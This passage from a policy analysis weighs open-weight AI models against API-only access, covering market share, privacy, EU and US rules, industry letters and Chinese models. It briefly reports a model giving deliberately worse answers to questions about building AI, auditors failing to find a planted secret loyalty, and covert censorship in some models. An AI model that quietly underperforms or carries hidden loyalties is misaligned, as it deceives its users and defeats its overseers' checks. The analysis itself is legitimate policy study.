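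The French council therefore wants Europe to have its own computing power and develop its own leading models. It warns that even data centres in France would not help if American companies used most of their capacity. Nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It had not settled how to pay for its wider technology package, which it estimated at €422 billion. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested concentrating on smaller models, which need less electricity and smaller data centres. These would be cheaper and suit much everyday work, but they would not replace Mythos for a team looking for flaws in a power grid's software.

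Open weights are most useful to a country as protection against suddenly losing access to a model. A foreign government can still block the country from getting next year's model or the chips to run it, but the country can keep using its old copy while it looks for an alternative. Anthropic's customers had no time to look for one when they lost access in June.

### How concentrated is the market?

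The most quoted market-share figures come from investors. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveys American businesses about the models they use. AIgazine gives the late-2025 results as roughly 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. An employee of an open-model company has also cited the total, 88%, as the three providers' share of business API use. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly (2025) pointed out about an earlier survey, so its ranking favours a company it partly owns.

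In a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, OpenAI was far ahead, with about 56% of spending on models. The Decoder reports the surveyed technology executives' expectations for 2026.

| Figures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% |
| Menlo Ventures, late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| a16z, forecast for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | 89% |

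The investors disagree about which company leads but agree that three companies get most of the business. Customers partly chose this concentration. More than a third of the companies in a16z's survey preferred closed models, and executives cited faster improvement, data security and a shortage of staff who could run a model themselves.

Data from OpenRouter seem to show the opposite. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on the service went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) found that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open.

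Both sets of figures can be right, because open models are so much cheaper. In June, a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a ratio of about 14. At that ratio, open models would get less than 10% of the money even if customers sent them 60% of their tokens. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since people use such a service partly to be able to switch between models. Its data leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and those that run open models on their own servers.

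Competition seems to limit what closed providers can charge. Axios attributes a fall in average token prices since mid-May to price cuts by the leading laboratories, which were trying to win back customers. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but kept it in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes that change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol is also closed, so competition between closed models can hold down prices.

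AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses must rent essential tools from a handful of companies. The danger seems greatest for work that only the very best models can do, because a cheaper open model is no substitute. But the article concedes that opening the strongest models may not end this dependence. If progress continues to require enormous sums, only a few rich companies will be able to train such models, and they may stop giving them away.

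### Who decides what people may ask?

FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model* reports that at least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8, but an average over all customers is a poor guide to how often biologists were switched. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models. Those questions matter to Anthropic's competitors, and a user who gets a worse answer may not notice, whereas one who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

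The June dispute also changed what people could use Fable 5 for. To restore access to the model, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. After the model returned, some users complained that it would not answer basic biology questions. Pressure from one government therefore changed the rules for customers everywhere, without a vote in any legislature.

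A company can also use its control to restrain a government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. If Claude's weights had been public, the Pentagon could have ignored Anthropic's objections and run the model itself.

A developer that publishes a model's weights still influences what the model says, because much of that influence comes from training. Airbnb uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model in customer service. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cited an earlier finding that Chinese models "covertly censor and manipulate information" to comply with Chinese law. Airbnb could fine-tune the model to answer differently, but it would first have to notice the problem, which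 is unlikely if customers ask only about hotel bookings.

### Privacy and the civil-liberties case

Anthropic kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, even for businesses with which it had previously agreed to keep nothing. The company acknowledged that this hurt goodwill with customers, but said it needed the data to study attempts to get around its safeguards. When a provider keeps records that help it catch criminals, it also holds other users' confidential information.

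API-only access can be dangerous for people whose own government is after them. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), Gladstein imagines a dissident planning a protest with the help of AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her plans, the authorities can ask the provider for them, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, her questions never leave it. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI, adds that closed models usually require a bank card, which billions of people don't have. Activists in the programme have used AI to build apps for the families of political prisoners and ways to communicate during internet shutdowns.

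AI Frontiers argues more generally that a closed provider can only promise confidentiality, whereas someone who runs a model locally has a technical guarantee. That guarantee protects only people who own suitable hardware, and Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. An activist who pays a hosting company to run a larger open model has to rely on the host's promise instead of the developer's. She may still be safer, since she can choose a host in a country whose courts would refuse her government's requests.

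A secret police force can also download the model and use it to read intercepted messages without any provider noticing. China can build its own models, so open weights from elsewhere add little to its power. A smaller dictatorship that could never train such a model may gain much more. Gladstein's examples are convincing evidence that open models help activists, but they can't show whether activists or dictatorships gain more.

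### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Supporters of open weights often say that publishing them democratises AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four things people mean by this: more people use AI, more people help develop it, more people share the profits, or the people it affects have a say in decisions about it. The table applies these four meanings to API-only access and open weights.

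| Aim | API only | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use | Helps anyone the provider accepts who can pay | Helps people whom providers exclude, if they can get hardware |
| Wider development | Only as far as the provider allows | Helps anyone with the skill and the hardware |
| Shared profits | Most of the money goes to the provider | Lowers prices and lets others build businesses |
| Shared decisions | The company decides, and can later let others decide | The company decides, and nobody can reverse it |

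Open weights do the most to widen who can develop models. Anysphere, for example, built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which it could not have done with Claude, whose weights are not public. Neither open weights nor API access does much to share profits with people who have no business of their own. To share profits more widely, Seger and colleagues discuss taxes and a "windfall clause", a company's commitment to give away a large part of its profits if they ever reach roughly 1% of the world's economic output.

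The four aims can also conflict. If the public had a say, it might choose to restrict a dangerous model, as it does with some medicines. Seger and colleagues point out that people can benefit from a drug discovered with a restricted AI system without using the system. They consider shared decision-making the most important aim, because the other three are good only if the people affected want them. By that standard, Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 was no more democratic than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. The June order came from an elected government, but it was sent in a letter on a Friday evening without reasons, so it does badly on another of Seger and colleagues' criteria, whether people can accept the process as fair.

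### Who profits from each argument?

The French council suspects that warnings about catastrophic risk serve a commercial strategy. If the most advanced technology is supposedly too dangerous for all but a few companies to have, those companies also keep the revenue. Brookings warns that a market dominated by a few closed providers could lead to rules that keep newcomers out. Such rules can hurt open models without mentioning them because, as AI Frontiers explains, a company that controls every copy of its model can comply with licensing and liability laws much more easily than one that has given copies away.

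Dario Amodei replied in July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that he called less capable open models "a public good" and opposed barring American companies from using Chinese ones. Anthropic also keeps safeguards that annoy customers, including blocked requests and the 30-day retention rule. A company that cared only about API revenue would probably have avoided both, although a reputation for safety may attract other customers.

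One way to test a company's sincerity is to see how it responds when a safety argument threatens its own sales. In June the government used such an argument against Fable 5, and Anthropic answered that weaker models could do the same things, so the added risk was tiny. Developers of open models defend their releases the same way. If Anthropic's tests were sound, so is the argument, and Anthropic should accept it from competitors whose evidence is equally good. Unlike the developer of an open-weights model, though, Anthropic could fix the flaw for every customer.

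Companies that favour openness have commercial reasons too, because free models can increase sales of what these companies charge for. Nvidia sells the chips that run most large models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. When a model is free, customers have more money left for hardware, and thousands of businesses running their own models are a broader market than a few giant laboratories. Nvidia also releases its own models and, according to Gladstein, bought Hugging Face. Microsoft, which also signed the letter, rents out servers on which customers can run models they have downloaded for free.

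Commercial interest does not explain every position. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although both earn their money mainly from closed models. But signing required little of them, and neither company has published the weights of its best model. Since nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell, results that outsiders can reproduce should count for more than either side's statements of principle.

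### Dependence on Chinese open models

A company that avoids American APIs often ends up with a Chinese model. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated this for seven months, examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They reported on 20 November 2026 that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

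The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought it because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen consider AI models harder to deal with because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also argue that China's government supports cheap models to create lasting dependence. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

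The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Unlike network equipment, a downloaded model doesn't need spare parts or updates from its maker. The chairmen say replacing a model can take months of work, which is expensive but still less time than the years it took to remove the equipment. If Beijing stopped future releases, American companies would fall behind gradually rather than suddenly losing their tools.

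Hidden behaviour is a better reason for concern. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss risks in Chinese models. This fits the experiments in which auditors failed to find a secret loyalty that researchers had planted. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because the same could be true of any AI system. DoorDash seems to agree that caution should not depend on a model's nationality. It told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses overlapping safeguards. That is good practice, but it works better against forbidden actions than against slightly slanted answers.

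*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the government to support American open models with public computing power, which Uren considers the more useful idea. In a July statement, the House Homeland Security Committee had already acknowledged that companies may want an alternative to a few closed providers. Brookings opposes banning Chinese models and points to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have left American buyers with higher prices and less choice.

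Anysphere, which belongs to SpaceX, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It could switch to SpaceX's own Grok models, but Airbnb and DoorDash would have to find an alternative elsewhere. They could download Amazon's Ergo, an American model released 11 days after the chairmen's report, though it was nearly six months behind the leading closed models when it came out.

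## What do governments require, and what do companies ask of them?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law against publishing a model's weights. Most rules on powerful models apply equally whether the model is offered through an API or as a download, although the EU exempts some open-source developers from part of the paperwork. The House chairmen want to limit who may use Chinese open-weight models.

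### The open-source exemption in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has four basic duties, even if it is based elsewhere. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use.

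People can inspect an open model themselves, so they depend less on the developer's documentation. But they can't tell from the weights whose books the developer used, so the duties on copyright and training data remain.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open-source if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses. Mistral Large 4 would probably fail this test, because anyone who wants to sell access to it needs an agreement with Mistral.

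The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can add other models because of what they can do. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights, because publication helps outsiders understand a model but doesn't prevent misuse. The Act's preamble also warns that developers may find it harder to comply after an open-source release, which gives them a reason to address the risks beforehand.

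The threshold may miss some dangerous models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a leading model. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would need about 42 trillion tokens. It could fall below the threshold despite nearly matching Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Outsiders can't be sure, because the rule of thumb leaves out the calculations in reinforcement learning. If GLM-5.3 is below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate it individually.

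A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that it acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would end access through an API but would not remove copies already downloaded.

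China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from, also has rules that cover both forms of release. Özcan and colleagues describe its 2023 measures on generative AI as mainly concerned with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing what an advanced model can do.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not distinguish between API access and open weights. It counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing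 catastrophic risks. This framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so a leak could be evidence that a company had failed to protect them, but deliberate publication would not.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on companies above the same revenue threshold. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours and can face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

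These duties apply to both forms of release, but their effects differ because a company can report only the incidents it learns about. A provider with good logs will find misuse of its API and may have to report it, while a company that publishes weights may never hear about the same misuse. Regulators who compared the number of reports could easily conclude that the open model was safer.

California's law probably doesn't apply to Z.ai. The company's 2025 revenue was far below the threshold for the heavier duties. By the same rule of thumb, GLM-5.3 would have needed more than 400 trillion training tokens to trigger the lighter duties.

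### Washington's changing position

In July 2025 the Trump administration endorsed open weights. A year earlier, NTIA had advised the government only to watch the risks and hold off on restrictions. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on encouraging open models, and FedScoop (2025) quotes its aim of "leading open models founded on American values". The administration hoped businesses and researchers around the world would adopt these models as standards, but it let developers decide whether to publish their models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

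After Mythos Preview, the administration paid more attention to hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order directing agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

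Trump's order rules out using this process as a basis for mandatory licensing. But ten days later, the government used separate export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It could help with the backlog of unfixed flaws Anthropic found, if it has enough people to check reports and write fixes.

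The order doesn't mention open weights, and a developer could in principle submit a model before publishing it. But on 4 August officials told AI companies in a closed meeting that open-weight models would be exempt. Accounts of the exemption differ:

- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story, reported that it covered Chinese models.
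- The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, which cites two unnamed sources, reported that it covered open-weight models in general.
- Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described it as an exemption for models made by American companies.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also described an exemption for open models. The simplest explanation is that the exemption covers all open-weight models, wherever they come from, and that each outlet emphasised a different group. But the evidence comes from unnamed people, not a public statement. Hess reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration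 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

The exemption probably makes little difference for Chinese models. The tests were voluntary, and a Chinese company had little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model. CAISI can still test open models once they are public, as it did with GLM-5.2. The government gave up more by exempting American open models such as Meta's, because it could have tested them while their developers could still change or cancel the release.

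The exemption also left closed American models facing more scrutiny than open Chinese ones. Five Democratic senators complained that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems would make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable. They wanted a law to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, opposed formal regulation, saying it would be obsolete within 48 hours. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's earlier proposal fell in between: an independent regulator that would give companies a significant say in safety reviews, according to The Straits Times.

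### Two bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models without restricting anyone's release. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), its sponsor, says it would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps companies from adopting American open models. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, security problems and help with weapons, and publish a comparison with American models.

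The bill has not become law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists it as H.R. 10152. The subcommittee approved it on 1 September and sent it to the full committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act would do more to regulate developers. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would base their duties on what a system can do. Companies training the most capable models would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Companies that only use other developers' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

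The bill belongs to a package that would also override state laws on how developers build AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, is revising it to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Trahan may be able to advance the bill without him next year.

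### The July letter

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 led some officials to consider restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and more than 270 by 3 August. Amazon, SpaceX and Hugging Face signed, as did many smaller companies that build products on open models.

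The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves or paying the highest prices for every task. They say competition then lowers costs, and customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power, invest in shared training data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

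They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers can find flaws and develop safeguards, which they compare with open-source software. The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for fixing them, because attackers can keep using an old version of a model.

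The letter supports rigorous evaluation and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". It's unclear whether a harm has to happen before it counts as demonstrated. If a laboratory test is enough, the signatories could accept a rule that applies before release, but if only actual attacks count, the evidence will come only after the weights are public.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) was surprised that the letter also defends distillation. The signatories call it a common technique for improving and checking models. They accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial measures against it instead of broad limits on distillation.

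OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that these three companies would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that hadn't signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

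### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the letter that these models widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains secretly for its army. He also worries that people will use AI for hacking or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights can add to that risk. He made three proposals.

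**Chip controls.** Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. These measures would take effect before a model exists, so they wouldn't depend on controlling downloaded copies. The White House has accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suggests that Chinese developers want these chips and that existing controls can be evaded.

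The American government has also loosened some chip controls, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had been shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. Lawmakers now want to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

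Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish weights. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains that companies short of advanced chips benefit when outside developers improve their models and make them run more efficiently.

Amodei thinks industrial-scale distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He and the letter's signatories both support targeted measures against improper extraction, but they may disagree about which uses of a model's answers are improper. A law could punish companies for using fake accounts to get around a provider's limits and still allow distillation from models whose licences permit it.

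Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether an open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce it.

All three measures would burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but the third would also apply to Anthropic's own models. That makes the third measure the best evidence against the accusation that Anthropic only wants protection from competition, although a rich company can afford testing more easily than a new one. The White House exempted open models from its voluntary tests eight days after Amodei's reply.

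### OpenAI's position

OpenAI had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models before signing the letter, according to Lichtenberg (2026). On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3 and warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Brockman's warning is consistent with OpenAI signing the letter, since a company can expect a release to cause harm and still think prohibition is the wrong response. But he puts much more weight on attackers than the letter does. His warning also fits OpenAI's practice of publishing gpt-oss after testing how dangerous it could become, while keeping its stronger models closed.

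*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that such alarm might be greater than the threat justified, noting that Kimi K3 had failed to complete any exploits. But GLM-5.3 later completed some in Anthropic's tests.

### Four policy options

| Option | Whom it binds | Can it be enforced against downloaded copies? | Can it be enforced against foreign developers? | Cost to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
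| No restriction on release | Nobody | No | No | None |
| Testing before any release | Every developer within the government's reach | No, but it can prevent or delay the first download | Only if they cooperate or need the market | High |
| Tiers set by measured capability | Developers of the most capable models | No, but it can prevent or delay the first download | Only if they cooperate or need the market | Low below the threshold |
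| Bans on use | Users in that country, or only contractors and agencies | Only where inspectors can find them | Indirectly, through lost customers | High for those that build on banned models |

With **no restriction**, hacking and fraud would still be illegal. In June, Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI. This option avoids the cost of regulation, but the government can act only after somebody has misused a model, and only against people it can identify and reach.

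A government that doesn't restrict releases can still try to influence which models people choose. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that China doesn't dominate the field. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. Ordinary businesses might choose better American models, but attackers could still use whichever model refused least.

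A requirement to test every model before release would apply to university projects and hobbyists as well as large companies. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. If each model took one working day to test, 100 testers would need about nine years to test them all. Most of that work would be wasted on models too weak to add serious danger.

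**Tiers set by measured capability** avoid much of this problem. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others, so it makes little sense to treat all open-weight models alike. They want developers to share more capable models when there is good evidence that this is safe, and to restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's testing proposal also focus on the most capable systems.

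A regulator first has to decide which models to test. Training compute is an easy criterion to define, but it can mislead. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and reported that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A regulator that had tested only GLM-5.2 would have missed the improvement. Regulators would probably do better to run a cheap screening test after every major update, then a full test on models that score well.

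Even a well-designed threshold can't control what people do after release. Someone could download a model just below the threshold and train it further until it exceeds it. A regulator could require an identifiable company to submit its altered model for testing, but an anonymous developer could post one online.

Foreign developers are the largest gap in any testing rule. A government could bar cloud companies on its territory from offering untested models, which would give a developer such as Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate. But people could still run the weights themselves or use a host abroad. Amodei acknowledges that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from an attack. An agreement on hacking seems harder, since governments hack one another.

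Tiered testing still seems the best of the four options for reducing misuse. It examines the few models most likely to increase the danger while their developers can still stop a release, and it exempts most small developers. Without China's cooperation, though, it would mainly delay American and European models.

### Why a ban on use does little against attackers

If the United States banned a Chinese model, law-abiding American companies would stop using it, but criminal groups probably would not. They already break laws against hacking and extortion, and many are abroad, where the ban would not apply. Amodei makes the same argument and adds that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

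GZERO Media reports that the White House considered putting Chinese developers on the US Entity List to cut off American access to their models. The list restricts American exports to the companies on it, which can make it harder for them to buy American chips, but listing a company doesn't remove its weights from the internet. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's researchers could still download the model.

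Bans on use make more sense for protecting particular systems from hidden behaviour or dependence on a foreign supplier. Mint reported that the government banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies' systems in October. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House chairmen want to extend that ban to all models developed in China and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. These measures would add to their proposed limits on contractors and critical infrastructure.

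These narrower bans are easier to enforce than a ban on everyone because the government can inspect its own systems and cancel contracts. But the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warn that renamed models are hard to trace. A contractor using Anysphere's Cursor programming tool, for example, might not know that it was relying on a Chinese model. To enforce these bans, the government would have to require suppliers to disclose which models their products contain.

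A broader ban could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models blocked the work. Under such a ban, a law-abiding company in the same position would have to find another capable model it could run itself, while an attacker could keep using GLM-5.2.
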